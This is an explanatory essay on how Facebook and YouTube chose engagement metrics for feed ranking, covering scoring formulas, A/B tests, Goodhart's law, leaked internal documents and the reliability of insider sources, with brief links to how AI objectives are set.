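# How Social Platforms Chose Their Engagement Metrics: Insider Accounts and What They Suggest for AI Objectives

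## How a feed is ranked and how its target is set

Social platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) show each user a feed, a scrolling list of posts or videos. Facebook's feed was once in chronological order. Software now orders the feed separately for each person, largely by predicting whether that person will click, like, comment, share, keep watching or come back tomorrow. The industry calls these countable actions engagement. Each company picks a few engagement figures, tells its staff to raise them and tunes its software to match, so the choice of figures affects what billions of people see. Most of what outsiders know about how companies made this choice comes from leaked documents, court exhibits, whistleblowers and former employees. AI developers face a similar choice, because they too train software toward something they can measure in place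 of what they want.

### From candidate posts to a sorted list

*News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (Mosseri, 2018) describes Facebook's ranking as having four elements: an inventory of available stories, signals about them, predictions, and a relevancy score for each story. Facebook's parent company, called Meta since 2021, publishes a longer description of the same process.

The system first collects new posts, and older ones with new activity, from the user's friends, Groups and Pages, excluding anything flagged for breaking the rules. It then looks up thousands of signals about the user, the author and the post, from how often the user interacts with the friend who posted to the battery level of the user's device. More than a hundred models use these signals to predict, for example, how likely the user is to comment on the post, share it or hide it, or how long they will spend on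 its video. One model estimates how many further comments and replies the post will get if the user comments or shares. Another estimates whether the user would find the post "worth your time", a question Facebook asks samples of users in surveys. The system combines the predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. It then spreads out posts from the same source and adds recommended material and advertisements. Instagram uses over 1,000 models, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025).

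The combining step is ordinary arithmetic:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + wₙ × P(action n)

P is the predicted probability that this user will take the action on this post, and w is the weight the company gives that action. *Instagram Explore*, a technical write-up of Instagram's recommendations page, has the same formula with a negative term: a weight times the probability of a click, plus a weight times the probability of a like, minus a weight times the probability that the user asks to see fewer posts like it. The write-up calls the result "expected value", which is literally correct. If a like is worth one point and a comment five, the score is the average number of points that showing the post will earn. Where a model predicts seconds of viewing instead of a probability, the seconds take the place of P.

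Here is an example with invented numbers. A like counts 1 point and hiding a post counts −20. The last two columns give the scores when a comment counts 5 points and when it counts 20.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(hide) | Score, comment = 5 | Score, comment = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Link to a news article | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
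| Angry political post | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0.86 |

With the lower weight, the holiday photo ranks first and the political post last. With the higher weight, the political post ranks first (it ties with the photo at a comment weight of 16). The users and predictions are the same in both columns, and the order changed only because somebody at the company decided that a comment was worth twenty likes instead of five. Machine learning supplies the probabilities, but people have to decide what a comment is worth. Analysts can fit the weights to another measure, such as survey answers or return visits, but someone still has to use judgment to choose that measure.

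Real systems are more complicated than the table shows. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) describes Facebook's as "incredibly complex, with many layers". Meta also weights each prediction differently depending on the person and the post. For somebody who never presses Like, time spent reading may be a better sign of interest.

### Goal metric, ranking score and launch rule

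A ranking score applies to one user, one post and one moment. Managers judge the team that builds the ranking system by whether it raises a goal metric, which usually covers all users over a day or a month. Examples of goal metrics include monthly active users, the number of people who use a service at least once in a month; watch time, which YouTube adopted as its target; and "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), the weighted count of reactions, comments and shares that Facebook introduced for 2018. A company also needs a launch rule, which managers use to decide whether to release a proposed change to everybody.

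Suppose a team has to raise daily active users. One of its engineers guesses that people who get more comments will come back more often, and so raises the weight on comments in the ranking score. The score now favors posts likely to draw comments, but the team's goal is still to raise daily active users. The new weight reaches the public only if it passes the launch rule, which might require that daily active users rise and that nothing on a list of other metrics gets worse.

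Public argument tends to confuse the ranking score, a team's goal, and the rule for approving changes. "The algorithm optimizes for time spent" can mean that predicted viewing time enters the score, that a team's goal is measured in minutes, or that managers turn down changes that reduce viewing time. Anyone trying to change the system needs to know which is meant, because taking viewing time out of the score achieves little if managers still reject every change that lowers it.

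Facebook also tied employees' bonuses to its goals. Lev-Ram (2019) reported in *Facebook's Employee Bonuses Now Hinge on 'Social' Progress* that until 2019 the bonus formula had six factors, including user growth, more sharing by users and better products. That year the company added progress on problems such as misinformation and hate speech.

The launch rule normally relies on an A/B test. The company randomly assigns users to groups, gives each group a different version of the product and compares what the groups do. Because the assignment is random, any difference too big to be explained by chance must come from the change to the product. A service the size of Facebook can run a test on a small fraction of its users, since 0.05% of two billion people is a million.

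In *Lecture*, a 2017 talk to startup founders, Alex Schultz, then a vice president of growth at Facebook, gave the manager's case for such tests. He argued that if everyone knows the goal, staff can run a test and see whether the number moved before they go to the chief executive, who no longer has to sit through a debate on every decision. He also teased founders who say they believe in science and then ship the version that lost the test. Deciding this way is fast, but an effect that nobody has put into a metric plays no part in the decision.

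The usual partial remedy is a guardrail metric, a number that a change must not worsen if it is to launch. For instance, a team may raise comments so long as users do not hide more posts. Averages can still mislead. Schultz described a sidebar that Facebook had added to its website to show a running list of friends' activity. It did well among people with big monitors and many friends. But on the narrow screens of internet cafés in the Philippines, it pushed friend suggestions down out of sight, and people who rarely used Facebook made fewer friends. Facebook understood the problem only when it compared small screens with large ones.

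The other difficulty is that a two-week A/B test cannot detect damage that takes six months to appear. Schultz's advice on notifications contains an example. A company that pesters its keenest users gets more visits until those users block its notifications, and after that it can hardly ever reach them that way again. To catch slow effects, companies keep a holdout, a group of users who stay on the older version for months while everyone else moves to the new one. Facebook did this with its ranking. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, list a leaked document about a survey of the "2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout".

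### Proxies and Goodhart's law

All of these numbers are proxies, measurable substitutes for something valued but hard to measure. Meta says it uses so many models because "no one prediction is a perfect gauge" of whether a post is valuable to someone. Its stated aim is for the app to be valuable to people in the long term, which can't be measured directly. A survey answer probably comes closer than a click, but few people answer surveys, and those who do may not be typical.

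An imperfect proxy can serve well enough while people only watch it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s, is the principle that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. A proxy normally moves with the thing it represents, but when people are rewarded for raising the proxy, they look for the easiest way to do so, which may do nothing for the thing itself.

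Schultz worked at eBay before Facebook. In *Lecture 6*, a 2014 class for student founders, he said that eBay paid outside marketers, known as affiliates, for each new user who registered and confirmed the account. When somebody searched the web for a trampoline, the affiliates sent that person straight to eBay's registration form. In 2004 eBay changed the terms and paid only for new users who had also bid on, bought or listed something. Affiliates began sending the trampoline shopper to a page of trampolines instead. Confirmed registrations from affiliates fell by about 20% overnight. The number of new users who traded dipped by about 5%, then began to grow much faster than before. Schultz was recalling round figures ten years later, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their being exact. eBay benefited from moving to a better proxy, but it was still a proxy, since a person can place one bid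 and never return.

### Facebook's growth team and the active-user goal

Facebook was using a single number, growth, to guide its decisions before it had a growth team. Kagan, who was employee number 30 and lasted nine months, remembers proposing that the unprofitable company sell tickets to events. Mark Zuckerberg refused, wrote GROWTH on a whiteboard and from then on asked whether each idea helped growth. Employee number 29 had joined in July 2005, so this happened around then. Kagan tells the story as a business lesson, so he may have simplified it to make the point clearer.

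Naomi Gleit, Facebook's 29th employee, became one of the growth team's leaders. When sign-ups slowed in late 2007, Zuckerberg picked a team of five to revive them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Naomi Gleit helps keep Facebook growing* (2012). The Financial Times' *How Facebook grew too big to handle* describes a team of Schultz and seven others. Chamath Palihapitiya, who set up the team, named six people as its first leaders in a 2012 answer reprinted in MOI Global's *Chamath Palihapitiya Spotlight*. By then the team had more than 150 members. Palihapitiya later wrote in Social Capital's *Deep Dive* that it took Facebook from 50 million users to over 700 million. In *Facebook Growth Focus*, Palihapitiya (2018) says that from 2008 to 2011 growth was all anyone discussed at every level of the company.

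Facebook used monthly active users as its metric. Rivals such as Myspace were publishing counts of registered users, which can only go up because people who stop using the site stay registered. Zuckerberg held staff to the active count and published it so that, as Schultz put it, the whole world would hold Facebook to it too.

Schultz's main argument for having one such number is that it coordinates people's work. Schultz quoted a colleague's version of this: "if you are a growth team your product is a number." In the 2017 talk, Schultz imagined ten sensible people in a company, of whom five want more monthly users, one wants revenue, two want more time spent, and two want more posts. These aims are all reasonable, but they pull the product in different directions. The person who wants revenue would show a new user advertisements at once, while the others would rather show that user some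 friends. A manager of a hundred people cannot supervise every such choice, but can tell everyone which number to use in making them.

This is a strong argument for choosing some number, but a much weaker argument for any particular one, and Schultz acknowledged that the alternatives were all reasonable. The case for monthly users was that everything else, including revenue, depends on people coming back at least once a month.

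The choice shaped the team's daily work. Schultz explained that Facebook had at first looked at net growth, and he used made-up figures to show what that concealed. If a million people sign up in a week and the total rises by 800,000, the net loss of existing users is 200,000, but 1.3 million may have stopped using the service while 1.1 million lapsed users returned. Seen this way, keeping people matters more than recruiting them. The team therefore looked for what correlated with staying, and found that the more friends new users had in their first two weeks, the more likely they were to remain. Facebook then concentrated on getting people to ten friends in 14 days, a figure that Zuckerberg mentioned in a public talk. Schultz admitted that nothing special happens at ten. The curve is smooth, and "we picked a point on the curve." The correlation also does not prove that an extra friend makes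 anyone stay, since sociable people may both add friends and stay. Palihapitiya's 2012 answer stresses experiments that separate cause from effect, so the team was at least aware of the problem.

Facebook's goal became stricter over time. According to a Bloomberg column that Asharq Al-Awsat republished, someone asked Schultz in 2015 whether Facebook's guiding metric had ever changed, and he answered "MAP to DAP", meaning from monthly to daily active people. The column also reports that when people were drifting away, Facebook got their friends to send them friend requests so that it had something to notify them about. It also recalls a March 2019 interview in which Schultz took a recovery in active users in some Western markets as a sign that Facebook was getting rid of toxic content. A count of active users can't support that conclusion, because people may return to a service because of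 toxic content as well as in spite of it.

It is hard to know how much Facebook's growth team contributed, because people wanted the product anyway and nobody tested how Facebook would have done without the team. Its veterans naturally rate its contribution highly, though Schultz was careful on this point.

The starkest defense of the growth goal is "The Ugly", a memo that Facebook vice president Andrew Bosworth posted internally on 18 June 2016. The Next Web's *Top Facebook exec defended data collection in leaked 2016 memo* (2018) prints it in full. Bosworth wrote that connecting people could help somebody find love, but that someone could also die because of bullies or in a terrorist attack planned with Facebook's tools. "And still we connect people," he wrote. He called connecting more people more often "*de facto* good" and said this was perhaps "the only area where the metrics do tell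 the true story". He used this to justify all the work done for growth, including "questionable contact importing practices" and wording that kept people findable by their friends. He added that Facebook would not be half its size without such tactics.

Bosworth's premise implies that the proxy and the thing valued are the same. If more connection is good by definition, no harm it causes can count against the metric.

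BuzzFeed News published the memo in March 2018, and Bosworth and Zuckerberg both disowned it within hours. Bosworth said on Twitter that he had not agreed with the post even when he wrote it and had meant it to start a debate (Ortutay, 2018, *Facebook exec disavows his own his provocative memo*). Zuckerberg said that he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with it: "We've never believed the ends justify the means" (BuzzFeed News, *Zuckerberg Says He Strongly Disagrees With "The Ugly" Memo*). A former employee remembered the post as one of Bosworth's least popular. The memo is therefore poor evidence that Facebook's leaders thought deaths were an acceptable consequence of growth. It is better evidence of the company's tactics, because neither man disputed in his statement what Bosworth had written about contact importing or about how much of its size Facebook owed to growth work.

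### "Is Ranking Good?"

On 6 May 2018, a few weeks after the memo came out, a Facebook employee asked colleagues a more basic question in a presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?". The employee answered "Probably" and said that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous at Facebook". The presentation is among the Facebook Papers, the internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, passed to the US authorities in 2021. Cameron and colleagues published it for the news site Gizmodo.

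Facebook's own experiments supported ranking. Wherever the company switched it off, "usage and engagement immediately drops", and the employee called the evidence extensive and nearly universal. The argument against ranking was that it changes what friendship means on the platform. In a feed ordered by time, a dull acquaintance's posts get in the way of better ones, which is a reason to decline the friend request. A good ranking system buries those posts, so people accept more requests. A friend request used to mean "I care about you", but under ranking, the employee wrote, it means "I might conceivably care about something you share someday." The employee thought this discouraged personal sharing, presumably because few people confide in an audience of near-strangers, and that it let bad content travel further through the extra connections. Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic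 feed is good for users* also quotes a warning from the presentation that problematic content is often more engaging, so a feed ranked by engagement may favor it.

Other employees disagreed in the comments. Gizmodo's account doesn't include their arguments, so it is hard to tell whether they rejected the claim about friendship or accepted it but thought the tradeoff was worthwhile.

*Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) describes an experiment from February 2018 in which a Facebook researcher all but turned off feed ranking for 0.05% of users. According to Kantrowitz, those users hid 50% more posts and saw twice as many from public pages they did not follow, and MSI fell by 20%. The researcher kept the system's first layer, which sorts for harmful material before engagement is considered, but still found that "integrity bad metrics" had "shot through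 the roof". People spent longer scrolling in search of something interesting and saw more advertisements, so revenue rose, but the number of sessions gradually fell. The unranked feed would have passed if the goal metric were minutes or revenue and Facebook had only a few weeks of data, but it failed on sessions and on hidden posts, which could have served as a guardrail.

The result is evidence against simply abolishing ranking, but it does not answer the employee's worry about friendship, and a test of this design could hardly do so. People in the unranked group kept the friend lists they had built up under ranking, which included many acquaintances whose posts the software used to rank low. The growth team had spent a decade helping to fill those lists, because friend counts predicted who would stay. Nearly all the friends on them still had ranked feeds and went on posting as before. An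 unranked feed was bound to look bad under those conditions. To find out whether people would choose friends more carefully and share more without ranking, Facebook would have had to turn it off for a whole connected population, perhaps a country, and wait.

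## The insider sources and how far to trust them

Outsiders can read "Is Ranking Good?" and the results of the unranked-feed experiment because Frances Haugen leaked the documents. Most other evidence about engagement metrics comes from lawsuits, sworn testimony and books. These sources differ in who chose the material, what that person wanted to prove, and how long after the events they were recorded.

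### The Facebook Papers

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 and worked on its Civic Integrity team, which dealt with political misuse of the platform. She photographed documents with her phone and gave the files to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, in summer 2021, according to New America's *Meta's Missteps* (2023). The cache holds more than 1,300 documents, according to *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues. They include research reports, proposals, presentations and conversations between employees.

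The files Haugen copied are not a random sample of Facebook's documents. She was working with Jeff Horwitz, then a reporter at the Wall Street Journal, and she told Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’*, that they were "pencilling the lines together". She thinks she got at least half of the material out in a couple of weeks. Someone hurrying to find evidence of harm has little reason to photograph a routine note about a metric that worked.

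Gizmodo is one of two places where the public can see the files. It released nine batches between April 2022 and June 2023. The additions in its log total 180 documents, about 14% of the cache, and the batch of 2 May 2022 contained 37 on ranking. Six outside experts, from universities and the American Civil Liberties Union, advised on what to redact. According to Cameron and colleagues, the files were redacted because some documents describe how Meta fights sex trafficking, disinformation and voter manipulation, and some contain private details about junior employees or users in the company's studies.

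The other collection is FBarchive, run by the Public Interest Tech Lab at the Harvard Kennedy School. According to The Journalist's Resource's *FBarchive*, the lab received roughly 20,000 images and more than 800 documents from an anonymous sender in November 2021, and opened them to anyone with a free account on 18 October 2023. The two document counts differ, perhaps because there is more than one way to group 20,000 photographs into documents. The lab removed the names of ordinary employees but kept those of top executives and other public figures.

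These redactions are reasonable, and a reader can still see when Mark Zuckerberg is speaking, but they often hide whether the person who wrote an anonymous note ran a team or had joined the month before.

The sources also have gaps. Gizmodo's index lists parts 2, 4 and 5 of a series called "The Meaningful Social Interactions Metric Revisited", but not parts 1 and 3. FBarchive's material starts in 2016, so it misses the years when Facebook's growth team was choosing its goals. The main witnesses for those years are Schultz, Palihapitiya and others who chose them.

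### Why an employee's note is not company policy

Many of the files are posts and comments from Workplace, an internal discussion board that looks much like Facebook. New America describes an exchange in which Mike Schroepfer, then chief technology officer, asked staff what was slowing them down. One worker replied that something had to fail, often spectacularly, before anyone took an interest in fixing it, because "we reward heroes" more than people who prevent the need for them. The exchange drew nearly 900 likes. Many employees evidently cared about the subject, but the likes don't show whether the worker was right or what Schroepfer did next.

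The titles in Gizmodo's index show how much the documents vary. "Should We Reduce the MSI Weight of Sticker Comments?" is a question. "Planned MSI Metric Changes in 2020" is a plan. "[LAUNCH] Using p(anger) to Reduce the Impact Angry Reactions Have on Ranking Levers" appears from its label to be an announcement that a change has gone live. Only a launch note is direct evidence of what Facebook did. Readers need a later document to learn whether managers adopted a proposal, and the lack of one does not mean they rejected it.

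Facebook's researchers wrote for colleagues who could see the data and object, so an article that quotes a finding without those colleagues' comments leaves out the closest thing the finding had to peer review.

### Court exhibits and testimony

Documents from lawsuits are selected differently. During discovery in a US lawsuit, each side has to hand over relevant documents, including ones it would never have published, and lawyers then pick the few they want a jury to see. An exhibit is normally a whole email or slide deck with its date, sender and recipients, so a reader can check whether a quotation is fair in context. The lawyers' choice among thousands of emails is still partisan, but the other side has the same files and can answer with its own exhibits, which Facebook could not do when Haugen was choosing what to photograph.

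A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, deserves less trust than an exhibit, because lawyers combine short quotations in it to make an accusation. Washington and 32 other states sued Meta in October 2023 over harm to children. Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* (2023) reported that officials then used newly unsealed records to argue that Meta had disregarded its own employees' concerns. That was the states' reading of the documents, and Meta had yet to answer it in court.

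Witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie, and opposing lawyers can cross-examine them in court. They can still be biased or misremember. Haugen and Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who has testified about teenagers' safety, both want regulation, while serving executives have an interest in defending their company. The two sides also dispute who may testify. On the eve of the states' trial in August 2026, Meta asked for sanctions that would have kept a whistleblower off the stand. The judge refused and called the request a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness", according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*.

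Jurors in that trial heard from Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, and from current and former staff. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reported that the states' lawyers also expected to call Zuckerberg. Meta settled, so no jury decided what the states' exhibits proved. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Those suits will probably make more documents public.

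### Memoirs and company-approved accounts

Haugen's memoir, *The Power of One* (2023), is a first-hand source on why she took the files, but a weaker source on why Facebook adopted MSI, which happened before she arrived. There she relies on documents and what colleagues told her, so her book can't independently confirm the leak. *The Social Reckoning*, Aaron Sorkin's 2026 film about her, is not evidence. She told Cadwalladr that it is "inspired by" her story, not "based on" it, and that it compresses the timeline.

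Sarah Wynn-Williams's *Careless People* (2025) has a similar limitation. She was director of global public policy at Facebook from 2011 until the company fired her in 2017 (Ortutay, 2026, *'Careless People' author claims Meta surveilled her for a year*). She worked with governments and was gone before MSI took effect. The book may help show what executives cared about, but she was not in a position to watch engineers set weights.

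Meta disputes the whole book. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called it "false and defamatory" and said Wynn-Williams had avoided the usual fact-checking, while the publisher, Macmillan, stood by it. Within days of publication, Meta won an order from an emergency arbitrator, a private decision-maker who takes the place of a judge, at a hearing Wynn-Williams did not attend. Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025) reported that the arbitrator told her to stop promoting the book and, as far as she could, to stop its further publication.

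The ruling doesn't show whether *Careless People* is accurate. Meta's case rested on Wynn-Williams's severance agreement, in which she promised not to disparage the company, and such a promise can cover true statements as well as false ones. Stone, who called the book false, nevertheless presented the ruling as proof that it should never have been published.

Wynn-Williams sued on 25 June 2026 to lift the order and cancel the severance agreement, which she said she had signed under duress. Meta answered that she was using the courts to sell books. At a hearing in August, its lawyers argued that she had agreed to arbitration when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. The order was still in force when she gave the Orwell Lecture in London on 26 November, and she had to avoid speaking directly about her time at Facebook,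 as Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole* describes. On 4 December, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* that the order remained in force.

She testified before a Senate subcommittee in April 2025. But she can no longer give interviews about the book, according to *Emily Maitlis's diary* (Maitlis, 2026), a sympathetic account by the journalist who conducted her first broadcast interview. Reporters therefore can't question her about a date or a remembered conversation, as they normally would to test a memoir. The case may also discourage others, since former employees who signed similar agreements have a strong reason to keep quiet. The public record leans toward people who signed nothing or were willing to take the risk.

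Statements from Wynn-Williams and her supporters also need checking. In *Complaint*, Wynn-Williams (2026) says that Meta "does not and cannot deny the truth" of her disclosures, although Meta had publicly called the book false. In *Zuckerberg's increasingly bizarre war on whistleblowers*, Doctorow (2026) writes that the arbitrator "awarded" Meta $50,000 for each criticism, over $11 million in total. Ortutay reports only that Meta is seeking $50,000 per violation, and Wynn-Williams describes an action "seeking untold millions". Doctorow is probably wrong, since Wynn-Williams is unlikely to understate what she owes in her own lawsuit.

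Company-approved accounts, by contrast, tend to favor the company. John Doerr, a venture capitalist and early investor in Google, wrote *Measure What Matters* (2018) to promote a method of managing by numerical goals. In it, managers at YouTube, which Google owns, recount the history of their watch-time target. They saw the events firsthand and give figures that outsiders could not have obtained. But a book that recommends ambitious targets is unlikely to include one that did damage, and people who spent years trying to hit a number are not the best judges of whether it was the right one. Schultz's lectures and Meta's posts about its ranking system have the same weakness. They are most convincing when the speaker admits something awkward, as Schultz did when he said that nothing special happens at ten friends.

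Reporters' books fall between the leaks and the memoirs. Horwitz's *Broken Code* (2023) draws on Haugen's documents and on interviews with other insiders, who can explain what happened between one memo and the next. Horwitz could compare these accounts with the files, but readers mostly can't when the sources are unnamed. People unhappy with a company are also more likely to talk to a reporter about it. Since Horwitz helped shape the leak, *Broken Code* and the Facebook Papers are partly the same evidence.

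### Testing Meta's objection

Zuckerberg told investors in October 2021 that the press coverage was a coordinated effort to use leaked documents selectively and paint a false picture of the company. Meta has made a similar complaint about the states' lawsuit. The objection is partly right, because Haugen, the reporters, Gizmodo and the lawyers all selected documents, and none of them was trying to produce a balanced sample. Nobody can work out from these files how often Facebook put safety ahead of engagement, because decisions that went smoothly were less likely to end up in them.

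The objection is much weaker against a specific claim about what one document contains. If a launch note gives a new weight for a reaction, other notes about other weights don't make it untrue. Outsiders can also check some claims against a second source. They can compare the leaked notes with what Facebook told users when it announced the MSI change in January 2018, and Haugen's claim that employees' bonuses depended on MSI with Lev-Ram's report on the bonus formula, which came out two years before the leak. The second source has to be independent. Twenty news stories about one leaked slide are still one source, and checking them against the slide confirms only that the reporters copied it correctly.

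Outsiders can't check other claims, because they can't rerun Meta's internal experiments, see the tests that Haugen didn't photograph, or hear what executives said in a meeting that left no notes. Meta can supply the missing context, as it did in September 2021 when it published two of the leaked Instagram slide decks with its own annotations. Where it has complained of selective quotation but kept the rest of the file private, the complaint justifies caution about the document but doesn't justify discarding it.

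### Dates, and the tilt toward Facebook

The most useful fact about a source on each company's decisions is when it was written. A dated document from before a decision is better evidence of the reasons for it than a later recollection, because its author did not yet know how things would turn out and had no lawsuit to win or book to sell. People who look back tend to remember having had good reasons for what worked and doubts about what didn't.

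The rule has limits. A memo written before a decision may be a sales pitch, and the decision-maker may never have read it. It can show which arguments were available, but meeting notes, where they exist, are better evidence of which one won. A later recollection can also be strong evidence when it damages the person giving it. Bosworth's "The Ugly" is a harder case because he later disowned it, and we can't tell from the memo's date whether he meant what he wrote.

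Facebook is the only one of these companies with a large leaked archive, which distorts any comparison between them. For YouTube, the best account of the choice of watch time comes from the managers who made it. The record for TikTok consists of a few leaked papers and court filings. Twitter published part of its ranking code in 2023, which gives a formula but few of the reasons behind it, and OpenAI's decisions are known largely from the company's own posts. Facebook's staff argued about metrics in writing, on a board that thousands of colleagues could read, and one of them photographed the posts. Employees elsewhere may have had the same arguments in meetings or in files that nobody has leaked. If Facebook seems unusually troubled by its metrics, or unusually cynical about them, part of the reason may be that outsiders have read its internal discussions.

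## YouTube: from views to watch time

Cristos Goodrow moved to YouTube from another part of Google in February 2011 and took over its search and recommendation software. At the time, YouTube's managers measured success in views, the number of times people started a video. Google had recently built a machine-learning system that chose recommendations to maximize views, and views went up a lot. Goodrow later told Tandon, who interviewed him for Businessworld magazine, that the system was like a rocket booster, which speeds a product up in whatever direction it points.

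When the team looked at individual visits instead of totals, it found that worse search results were producing more views. In one visit, someone searched for a boxing match. The top result had a thumbnail (the still picture that advertises a video) that made it look like the fight, but the video was of someone talking about it. The viewer gave up within a minute and opened three more videos before finding the fight. That visit produced five views, where a good search result would have produced one. The software was putting unwanted videos ahead of the ones people were looking for because each video they opened counted as a view.

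Video creators had learned what attracted views. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a 2012 post addressed to them, YouTube conceded that its old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and gave cleavage thumbnails as an example.

### Two rankings of the same videos

Goodrow wanted to count minutes instead. For any video that the software might show, the expected viewing time is:

expected minutes = P(click) × average minutes watched after a click

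The table applies this to four videos. The first pair is the boxing case and the second is an example Goodrow gave his colleagues, but the numbers are invented.

| Video | P(click) | Minutes per click | Clicks per 1,000 showings | Minutes per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man talks about the fight, misleading thumbnail | 0.20 | 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
| Footage of the fight | 0.08 | 6 | 80 | 480 |
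| One-minute lesson on tying a bow tie | 0.10 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Ten-minute comic video about tying a bow tie | 0.06 | 4 | 60 | 240 |

The misleading video ranks above the video of the fight by clicks but far below it by minutes watched, because disappointed viewers who clicked on the false thumbnail don't stay for six minutes. Ranking by minutes also puts the comic bow-tie video above the lesson that teaches people to tie one.

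### Goodrow's argument and the resistance to it

Goodrow embraced that second result. In September 2011 he emailed YouTube's leaders under the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". Goodrow and Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, recount the reaction in *Stretch*, the chapter on YouTube in John Doerr's *Measure What Matters*. Many people at Google thought the idea was heretical, since they had built Google Search to send users to another site as fast as possible. When Goodrow asked them whether a short or a long video on tying a bow tie should come first, they chose the short one, so that the viewer could get to their event. Goodrow chose the long one, even though the viewer "may or may not know how to tie a bow tie" at the end of it. He argued that YouTube's job was to keep people engaged, and that viewers were "by definition" happier watching seven minutes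 of a ten-minute video, or even two, than all of a one-minute video.

The boxing case is good evidence that minutes are a better proxy for value than clicks, but no evidence that more minutes always mean more value. Goodrow had to treat that as true by definition, much as Andrew Bosworth later did at Facebook when he called connecting people good in itself. On the bow tie, Goodrow answered that anyone who only wants the lesson will choose the one-minute video. That is reasonable when both videos are on the screen, but weaker when the ranking determines which one the viewer sees.

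The change also met commercial objections. Optimizing for watch time would reduce views, the number that YouTube's staff and creators followed. It would also reduce revenue at first, because YouTube showed advertisements only before videos, and fewer video starts meant fewer advertisements. Goodrow needed six months to win the argument.

YouTube switched its recommendations to watch time on 15 March 2012, and daily views fell by about 20% in one day. "Everyone was about to go into therapy!" Goodrow recalled in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Creators called to say the site was broken. One, who had quit a job to make what Goodrow considered misleading videos, said he could no longer pay his mortgage. Goodrow swung between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and were watching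 for longer. He told Tandon that the change produced the second-largest rise in watch time in YouTube's history, and that most of the misleading videos began to disappear.

This change would have failed by a wide margin under a launch rule based on views. An A/B test could show YouTube's leaders that views would fall and watch time would rise, but they had to decide by argument which metric to use. They gave up revenue and a fifth of their views, the company's best-known metric, for a better proxy. This counts against the idea that companies only pick metrics that make them look good. However, the loss of revenue was likely to be temporary, because people who watch for longer eventually see more ads.

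Creators soon tried to adapt. In its post, YouTube warned them against padding their videos and against shortening them to raise the share that viewers finished. YouTube designed the system to lengthen the whole visit, so it also gave a video credit for what people watched next.

### A billion hours a day

In November 2012, at a leadership meeting in Los Angeles, Shishir Mehrotra, who ran the technical side of YouTube, told a few colleagues that he was about to announce a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day, and asked when they could reach it. They thought 2015 was too soon and that 2017 "sounded weird", and they settled on the end of 2016 just before he went on stage. The only reason Wojcicki and Goodrow give for choosing a billion is the appeal of a round number. Mehrotra made the goal less daunting by pointing out that it was under 20% of the time the world spent watching television.

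They describe the goal as a tenfold increase. But YouTube's 2012 post put viewing at just over four billion hours a month, or roughly 133 million a day, so the target was probably closer to a sevenfold increase. Even that meant growing by more than 60% a year for four years. Managers set an objective for each year and smaller targets for each quarter. The book's version hides most of the figures but keeps the headings, which include growth in the main app and on televisions, a library of virtual-reality videos, and daily-hours targets for gaming and "kids' engagement".

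The Information reported that managers told employees the billion-hour goal mattered more than other metrics, including revenue. Wojcicki calls it "a religion at YouTube, to the exclusion of nearly all else". When she arrived in February 2014, growth was well behind schedule, and Goodrow presented 46 slides to her on the subject. His name appeared beside the goal at every weekly staff meeting, and he had told Mehrotra that he would resign if they missed the deadline. He believes they would have missed it if she had added three other goals of equal rank.

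Wojcicki worried that the billion-hour goal was too black-and-white. YouTube could reach it by attracting more daily viewers or by increasing the average time each one watched, and she saw more potential in finding new viewers than in "getting teenage boys to watch twice as much YouTube".

Goodrow insists that the team did accept losses for the sake of users. His example is a decision to stop recommending tabloid-style videos such as "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks, watch time was down by half a percent, but YouTube kept the policy. After three months, watch time in the affected group had recovered and then risen. The example shows how a short test can lead a team to reject a change that would raise watch time later. But it is weak evidence of how much watch time YouTube would give up permanently, because the loss was temporary.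 Goodrow also says that once the goal was set, "we never did anything without measuring impact on watch time". Anyone who proposed a change that might slow growth had to estimate the loss and then build agreement around it. He mentions no similar procedure for changes that raised watch time but might do other harm.

By 2016 engineers were looking for changes that would increase viewing by as little as 0.2%, and they found about 150 that year. Even at 0.2% each, those changes would have compounded to an increase of about 35%. YouTube passed a billion hours a day that autumn, ahead of schedule. In *You know what's cool?*, the public announcement, Goodrow wrote that the milestone "represents the enjoyment" of the videos people make, which equated hours with enjoyment publicly as well as internally.

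### Training a network to predict minutes

From 2015 YouTube made its recommendations with two neural networks, which Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin of Google described in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). The first network narrows millions of videos to a few hundred candidates, and the second, which is trained using watch time, ranks them.

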